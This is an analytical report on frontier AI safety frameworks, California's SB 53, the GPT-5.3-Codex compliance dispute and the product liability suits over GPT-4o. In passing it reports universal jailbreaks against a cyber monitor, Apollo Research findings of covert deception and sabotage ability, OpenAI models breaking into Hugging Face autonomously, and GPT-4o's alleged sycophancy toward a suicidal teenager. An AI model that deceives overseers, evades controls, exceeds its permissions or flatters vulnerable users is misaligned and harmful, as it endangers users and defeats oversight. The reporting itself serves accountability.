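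A number like this is easier to check than a promise to keep risk "acceptable", but it is an average over questions that xAI chooses. A model could answer every question about one pathogen and still pass if it refused nearly everything else on the list. People can also ask more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of working, 14 attempts would give someone roughly even odds of an answer, and 45 would give them about a 90 per cent chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse a similar one, but a person who finds a wording that works can reuse and share it.

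It therefore matters whether the test includes jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the watchdog AI Lab Watch complained that xAI had not said whether it does, or whether Grok 4 met the rule. The group considered the approach too weak to prevent misuse even if the test did include jailbreaks.

The framework also lets xAI release a model that fails a benchmark if the company expects the benefits to outweigh the risk. A model that is good at finding security holes, for example, may help defenders more than attackers, and a rigid cut-off would ignore that. But xAI itself weighs the benefits and risks of a product it wants to sell. The clause makes the 1-in-20 rule a default that management can override, so an outsider could not show that xAI broke its policy just by proving that a model failed the test.

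xAI's next model tested the policy almost immediately. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that Grok Code Fast 1 violated the framework soon after xAI published it. The argument was apparently about a different rule, which required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. xAI seems to have thought that the rule mattered less for a coding tool. AI Lab Watch replied that the rule had no exception for particular uses. The model stayed on the market.

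### How the frameworks score

xAI's framework is weak, but its competitors' are not much firmer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. They cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides how much to accept, how it reduces them, and who is in charge. Within a group, the more important criteria count for more. A criterion scores 0 if the framework doesn't mention it and 100 if it could hardly be better, and "we may" earns less than "we will".

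| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest overall) | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

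The bottom row shows that a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so the low marks don't come only from comparing a young industry with nuclear power. The gap is widest in governance, where a company could adopt ordinary practices such as internal audit without any new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero.

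Stelling and colleagues found other gaps in nearly every framework. Companies test for a fixed list of dangers and have no process for discovering new ones. All scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most use words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning. Companies mostly address the danger of losing control of a model by describing research they hope to do. The frameworks also use many phrases such as "as appropriate" where an outsider would want to know what the company will do.

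The study grades documents, not conduct, so a company could score well with a policy it ignores, or badly because it described a careful process poorly. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They disclosed this connection and published their reasoning for each score.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more of what companies do, with 37 indicators that include test results and whistleblower policies. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received an F. The index's reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, which made the thresholds "effectively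 non-binding".

The seven reviewers could weight the evidence as they liked, and some of them are prominent critics of the industry, so the exact grades don't mean much. The agreement between two quite different methods is more telling. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, xAI in the lower half, and every company far below full marks.

### Changing a promise before it binds

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it in time. xAI's February draft framework included example thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version dropped them. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI released between the two versions, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI broke no rule by dropping the thresholds, since it had offered them only as examples. But someone who read only the final framework would not learn that xAI's current model had exceeded them.

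Since its April 2025 revision, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI reasons that withholding a dangerous capability achieves less once it is freely available elsewhere.

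That argument is reasonable for a single release, but it becomes a problem when several companies reason the same way. A company can have weak safeguards and still be slightly safer than a competitor with almost none, so the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. Stelling and colleagues raise the same worry about all frameworks that measure risk against what competitors do. Kahn and Nolan reported that experts were divided, with some praising OpenAI for being open about its process. In the same revision, OpenAI dropped persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people, from the categories it would assess before release.

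Anthropic's change was bigger because its original promise had been stronger. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3, from February 2026, weakened that commitment and made a pause depend partly on what competitors were doing. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and the world might be no safer. It now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the industry should do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited the policy for its commitments to outside audits, but called the weaker pause commitment a "walk-back" and asked Anthropic to reverse it.

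Anthropic's argument is serious and may be correct. But the company already had competitors when it made the promise, and the promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became difficult. If a developer drops a commitment for reasons it could have foreseen at the start, outsiders should put less weight on its next one.

None of this clearly violates the Seoul commitments. Companies promised not to deploy a model whose risks they can't control, with no exception based on what competitors do, but the commitments let them change their approach if they publish their reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this. Google DeepMind has also kept revising its framework. On 17 April 2026, it added an earlier warning level for less extreme risks, which tightens the framework in that respect (Google DeepMind, 2025).

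### Whether criticism changed later releases

Stelling and colleagues argue that public grading can improve a company's behaviour, especially if a bad reputation makes it harder to recruit staff or deal with regulators. Google is the better example. It produced a model card three weeks after the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a longer report in June, and an answer about government testing in August. That November, it released Gemini 3 Pro and its model card on the same day. The criticism probably helped, although Google had said from early April that it would publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

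xAI is the harder case, and it suggests that reputation works mainly on companies that already care about this kind of criticism. Its website now promises "detailed model cards for each of our frontier models", in xAI's *Trust & Safety*. It replaced its framework in December 2025 and again in June 2026, and in the latest version xAI (2026) still reserves the right to change its approach as it learns more.

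On 7 July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported xAI's failing grade. The next day the company, which now operates as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it as the company's smartest model yet and its first release since going public. Forkast reported that it came with no model card or safety benchmarks, a year after Grok 4 drew the same complaint.

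SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch. It gives more information than the 1-in-20 rule would have required. In the company's own tests, which this time included jailbreaks, the model complied with 0.73 per cent of the requests it should have refused, or about 1 in 137. The card is less helpful on biology, where it describes Grok 4.5's knowledge as "sub-threshold" without giving the threshold in that section. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), the example threshold for a test of practical virology skills was 15 per cent, and Grok 4.5 scored 65.5 per cent on a test of the same name. The company may have scored the two versions of the test differently, but a reader can't tell which limit the model stayed under.

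The delay fell from six weeks to six days, but it is hard to credit public criticism for the improvement because the rules had changed in the meantime. According to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, the watchdog the Midas Project had argued that launching Grok 4.5 without a transparency report may have broken California's SB 53, which allows fines for such violations.

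## GPT-5.3-Codex and the first complaint under California's frontier AI law

California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026 and requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. On 5 February, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Within days, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore the new law, which OpenAI denied. The dispute depends on how one clause is read, so it is a good test of how strictly developers can be held to their own rules once the law requires them to follow those rules.

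### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the act's full text. The act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. Like OpenAI's framework,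 the act therefore doesn't cover harm to individual users.

The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card can contain all of this.

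That rule would have settled the argument over when Google had to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google would have struggled to show that this was the main purpose of a trial offered to American college students. SpaceXAI's position on Grok 4.5 looks worse, because the model card is dated six days after the launch. Unless the company had published the required information elsewhere on its website by launch day, it seems to have violated the act.

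A "substantially modified" model needs a new report too, but the developer decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its framework. A case from the same month shows how much discretion this gives developers. On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract puzzles, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's account of these disputes, infers that users had been using a new, unannounced model for seven days. That is plausible, though the timing alone doesn't prove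 it.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. That exemption doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework, so a company that breaks its framework through an honest misreading has still broken the law.

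Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, or the damage reaches the catastrophic scale. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but no one is known to have been injured. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers the omission of such break-ins a mistake.

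Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under it. Members of the public can report an incident, but the act gives them no right to sue a developer over a bad release. It leaves their rights under other laws intact.

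### No minimum standard for safeguards

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its mitigations and its review of those mitigations before a release, and then to do what it described. The act sets no minimum standard for the safeguards and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. A company therefore complies with this duty if it follows its own framework, even a weak one, and violates it if it breaks a demanding one.

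A developer can also change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Outsiders might therefore not learn of a weaker rule until several weeks after the company adopted it.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the act took effect. That document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Gallagher is a critic of these companies, but the incentive is clear, since a lawyer would advise a client to keep its most specific promises out of the document that the attorney general can enforce.

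Even a detailed framework may bind a company less than it appears to. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that OpenAI's policy doesn't guarantee any particular protective practice. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is about one of the few passages that looks like a firm requirement.

### The clause in dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes tests on hacking puzzles, known flaws in web applications and multi-step attacks on simulated networks. The model passed the company's threshold on all three, and it completed 12 of the 15 simulated network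 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was High, but applied the rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule it out.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High cyber rating leads to four responses. OpenAI must secure the model against theft, guard against misuse by outside users, and contribute to better cyber defence. It must also guard against misalignment, which here means the model itself acting against its developer's wishes, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. Only this last requirement is in dispute. The framework sets out the rule in a table, and the relevant entries are these:

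| Column in the framework | Entry for High cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model automates attacks or the discovery and exploitation of important security flaws |
| Associated risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk |
| Safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", for "large-scale internal deployment" |

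Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as all the steps of a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project reads the safeguards column on its own and concludes that OpenAI needed the safeguards because the model was High and OpenAI was using it internally. OpenAI reads that column together with the middle one. It argues that the safeguards exist to reduce the risk in the middle column, that this risk arises only if the model also has long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown any. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that proxy tests supported this conclusion and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed it.

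The rule concerns use inside the company. OpenAI could have sold GPT-5.3-Codex to the public without breaking the rule if it had not also deployed the model widely among its own staff. Although the law is largely about public releases, the first complaint under it concerned internal use that the public would never have seen.

### Which reading is better

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The framework's recurring test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk, and a model that can't act alone for long poses little risk of the kind described. The separate entry for long-range autonomy also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when a model is High in some category. This implies that OpenAI had the combination of long-range autonomy and High capability in mind.

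But the requirement's only condition is large-scale internal deployment. The phrase about autonomy appears in the explanation of why the requirement exists. If the drafters had wanted a second condition, they could easily have put it next to the first.

An appendix to the framework is even more awkward for OpenAI. It lists claims the company can make to show that it has guarded against misalignment, including that the model lacks autonomous capability. The suggested evidence is long-range autonomy evaluations showing that the model can't act alone as the threat model describes. That claim would be almost useless if the requirement applied only to models that already had this autonomy. The more natural reading is that the requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and that OpenAI could have met it by proving that the model lacked autonomy.

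OpenAI could not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, so it matters who has the burden of proof. According to the system card, the company had no robust evaluations for this and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line work. Weak tests favour the company if autonomy must be shown before the rule applies, because it can say that nobody has shown it, but they count against the company if it must demonstrate a lack of autonomy.

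The evidence about the model was mixed. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations. But OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

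OpenAI also applied precaution inconsistently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out the dangerous cyber skill, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of it. Applying the first approach to both questions would have triggered the safeguards.

The company also could not easily argue that it had the safeguards anyway. It had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months and thought the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring took place after the fact, so it could not stop harmful actions, and the company concedes in the system card that it would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low but non-zero rates of covert deception and a marked increase in the model's ability to sabotage AI research when told to. Apollo's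 tests were short and artificial, but the findings are still a reason to want the safeguards.

In a note in the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every High cyber model needed the safeguards, and it promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. This is a partial concession, since it means that a fair-minded reader could reach the Midas Project's view. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought it conceded too little, writing that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher says that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

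The Midas Project has the better case on the text. OpenAI may well have intended something narrower, but SB 53 holds a developer to the framework it published, and OpenAI could have amended it before the launch. Instead, the company explained its intention in a note near the end of the system card. Seven months later, the framework was still the April 2025 version.

The attorney general would find it harder to win a penalty. OpenAI could argue that the model never definitely reached High, that the framework doesn't define "large-scale", and that these safeguards are labeled "guidelines" in the column heading. The first argument is weak, because OpenAI said in the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards". It would be even harder to show that OpenAI misled the public, because it disclosed its interpretation on the day it released the model.

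Later events weakened OpenAI's position on autonomy. The OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion reportedly worked on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, who asked where the safeguards were now that a High model clearly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish what it learned. The intrusion can't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, but it means OpenAI's narrower reading would have required the safeguards by July.

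### What the attorney general has done

In February, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not since announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The Midas Project made a broader accusation in September. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet SB 53 and European requirements. The company uses this framework to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that none of the three major releases since May, including GPT-6 Astra, had come with these tiers. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained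 the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular regulations.

This complaint is easier to check than the February one, because anyone can look for the tiers in a system card. SB 53 requires the report at launch to summarise the assessments the company made under its framework and their results, so even if OpenAI assigned tiers internally, that would not obviously excuse leaving them out.

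In August, Bonta's office announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, and on 29 September it served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law. It sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". In July, OpenAI had called the attack "an unprecedented incident".

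The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices lets prosecutors rely on breaches of other statutes. Still, in the state's biggest case against a frontier developer so far, its lawyers led with older, more general laws. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of anyone paying a penalty under SB 53.

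### Laws that came closer to forbidding a release

California nearly had a stricter law. SB 1047, another Wiener bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk, and required them to undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut their models down.

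Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened an expert group, and the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes the bill as an attempt to carry out that group's recommendations. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry and gave up provisions on safety and liability.

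New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53.

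New York's amended RAISE Act appears to have dropped the ban on deployment. It still requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

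Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state requires this, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If such a law had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to decide which reading of the clause was correct, but because the audits are annual, that decision might have come months after the release.

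A ban on unreasonable risk would have raised different questions about GPT-5.3-Codex. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor that screens its conversations and found six universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work across many forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on about 78 per cent of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

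OpenAI released the model anyway. It reasoned that such jailbreaks are hard to find, that users who succeed can still be detected and banned, and that it could fix new ones quickly. That may have been reasonable, since no developer has a jailbreak-proof model and the same skills help defenders find and repair flaws. Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, a court could have examined this reasoning. SB 53 requires OpenAI to disclose its safety assessment but sets no standard for whether the company was right to accept the risk.

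### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of a transparency law can cite this dispute as a success. Because OpenAI had published two documents, outsiders could quote the clause, compare it with what the company did, and find its admission about its monitoring. OpenAI published such documents before SB 53 existed, but the act makes it harder for the company to stop publishing them.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the approach, arguing that developers hold most of the technical expertise and that governments need better evidence before they write firmer rules. SB 53 helps gather that evidence. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents, and another state department will recommend changes to the act's definitions. The report also accepts that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller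 reporting of serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

Dean Ball, who advised on that report and now works at OpenAI, goes further and sees the lack of prescription as a strength. Gallagher summarises his view as being that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The GPT-5.3-Codex case gives this view some support, because if OpenAI couldn't measure long-range autonomy reliably, legislators could hardly have set a sensible numerical limit on it.

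A general duty of reasonable care doesn't need a numerical limit. Courts apply that duty to doctors and engineers, whose methods also change, using expert evidence about what was sensible at the time. The stronger objection is that a developer wouldn't know before a release whether a court would later call the risk unreasonable. A cautious company might therefore hold back a useful model while a reckless one released its model anyway.

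The case against relying on transparency alone is that AI labs write their own safety rules and decide for themselves how those rules apply. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it. OpenAI faced similar pressure in February, because a finding of long-range autonomy would have obliged it to build protections it didn't have. There is no evidence that this influenced OpenAI's finding, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone independent to check it.

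OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, an act it once opposed, according to an August report (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Fortune (2026) reported that the company thought the rules should require more than reporting. A company under investigation has an interest in looking cooperative, and stricter rules may burden smaller competitors more than OpenAI. Even so, the request weakens the argument that developers could not operate under stricter rules.

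Gallagher prefers a system like financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards, outside auditors check the books and a federal regulator oversees the system. Independent standards would address the weakness of audits under a law like Illinois's, since an auditor who checks a company against a hollow framework will find that it complied. The system would take time to build, because AI testers don't yet agree on how to measure some of the abilities the standards would have to cover. A smaller reform, which could come sooner, would require a developer that finds its framework ambiguous to get an independent ruling or publish an amendment before it deploys the model.

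## GPT-4o and the product liability suits

SB 53 does not let members of the public sue over a bad release, so people who say a chatbot injured them have sued under older law, mainly strict product liability and negligence. Most of their American suits against OpenAI concern GPT-4o, which the company launched on 13 May 2024 and retired from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it he was thinking about suicide. He died on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued that August. The family's law firm, Edelson PC, filed an amended complaint that autumn. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress, and was still talking with him on the night he died.

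### How OpenAI allegedly rushed the launch

According to the complaint, Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, but Altman moved the launch to 13 May, and the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. When safety staff asked for more time for red-teaming, Altman personally overruled them. An employee later said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

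The complaint takes much of this from press reports, and OpenAI disputes that account. The company told *The Washington Post* in July 2024 that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it admitted the launch was stressful for staff. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side has to hand over documents, should show who asked for more time and how Altman answered.

Even if every allegation is true, the Raines still need to show that a normal schedule would have included a test that caught how GPT-4o would treat a suicidal teenager over thousands of messages. The staff who said they had been rushed were on the preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic dangers. OpenAI might have learned nothing about this problem from another month of that work.

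Their best evidence is two scores that OpenAI published in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5 per cent on a newer test with several rounds of conversation. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI tested GPT-4o on short conversations even though it had built the product for long ones. OpenAI designed the newer test to be harder, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI also published the result after Adam's death, so it is better evidence of what the company could have discovered in 2024 than of what it knew.

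### Design choices that favoured engagement

The Raines also blame the rules OpenAI wrote for the model. From 2022, its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". Five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Under the new rules, the model should let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but should not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations, though the model still had to avoid encouraging or enabling self-harm.

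The old rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, so the complaint overstates it by describing it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. OpenAI also had a respectable reason to change the rule, since a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. Even the clinicians whose open letter the complaint cites wanted ChatGPT to direct users to human help, which the old refusal didn't do. The more serious criticism is that OpenAI told the model to stay in the conversation without making sure it would stop agreeing with the user.

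Other features made this worse, according to the complaint. GPT-4o remembered personal details, imitated empathy and tended towards sycophancy, flattering users and affirming what they said. Adam's use rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, but the company didn't end the conversations or notify his parents.

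OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) expressed sympathy for the family but said the original complaint had quoted selective portions of Adam's chats that "require more context". The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In its formal answer, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it. This could all be true without answering the main allegation, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and still continue a dangerous conversation.

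### What OpenAI knew, and when

On 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam's death, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Users complained, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. On 2 May it said publicly that the model had been validating doubts and reinforcing negative emotions. Some expert testers had warned before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because its other tests and a trial with users looked good, a decision it later called wrong.

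OpenAI's admission was unusually frank, but it helps some claimants more than others. It can't show what the company knew while Adam was alive, but for someone who died in August 2025, it shows that OpenAI had known for three months that an overly agreeable model could reinforce a user's worst ideas. OpenAI would reply that withdrawing the update fixed the problem. This is only partly convincing, because the suits also concern the ordinary GPT-4o that stayed on the market.

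The Raines can point to the earlier system card for GPT-4o, in which OpenAI warned that users might become emotionally reliant on the model, mainly because of its humanlike voice. OpenAI published the card in August 2024, nearly three months after the launch and eight months before Adam died. A warning about reliance is much less specific than one about suicide, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to say that nobody foresaw the attachment.

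When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many people had protested. Lawyers on either side could cite the protests as evidence that people valued the model, which counts in favour of its design, or that some had come to depend on it.

### The coordinated cases

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, brought twelve suits together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* lists the suits as coming from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties. One judge now handles the shared evidence and legal questions, while each claimant keeps a separate claim. OpenAI supported the arrangement. The Raines opposed it, and it immediately delayed their case, because the court paused all twelve suits and blocked new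 discovery motions until a trial judge took over.

By 1 December 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four private suits filed on one day in October, when eight state attorneys general also sued the company.

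Not all of the suits concern suicide. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) covers a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose after GPT-4o allegedly acted as his "drug coach". Another case appears to involve a later model than GPT-4o. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* covers Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, whose father says that ChatGPT's talk of ancient philosophy convinced the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Mathias died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If the family can prove its claims, OpenAI will find it harder to blame one badly tuned release.

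### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Focal News describes this dispute as central to the coordinated cases. If OpenAI wins on this point, the families lose their strict liability claims but can still sue for negligence.

Older cases give some support to both sides. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the publisher of a guide to wild mushrooms after relying on it and becoming seriously ill. A federal appeals court ruled that product liability law covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book. But it accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them much as they use a compass.

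Judges have also disagreed about whether product liability law applies to social media. In 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles rejected product liability claims against the big platforms but let a negligence claim go ahead. A month later, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers examined the platforms' features one at a time and treated some, such as inadequate parental controls, as possible product defects.

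The closest ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had grown attached to a character on Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional personas. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the design-defect claims proceed. She held that the app was a product insofar as the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than ideas its characters expressed.

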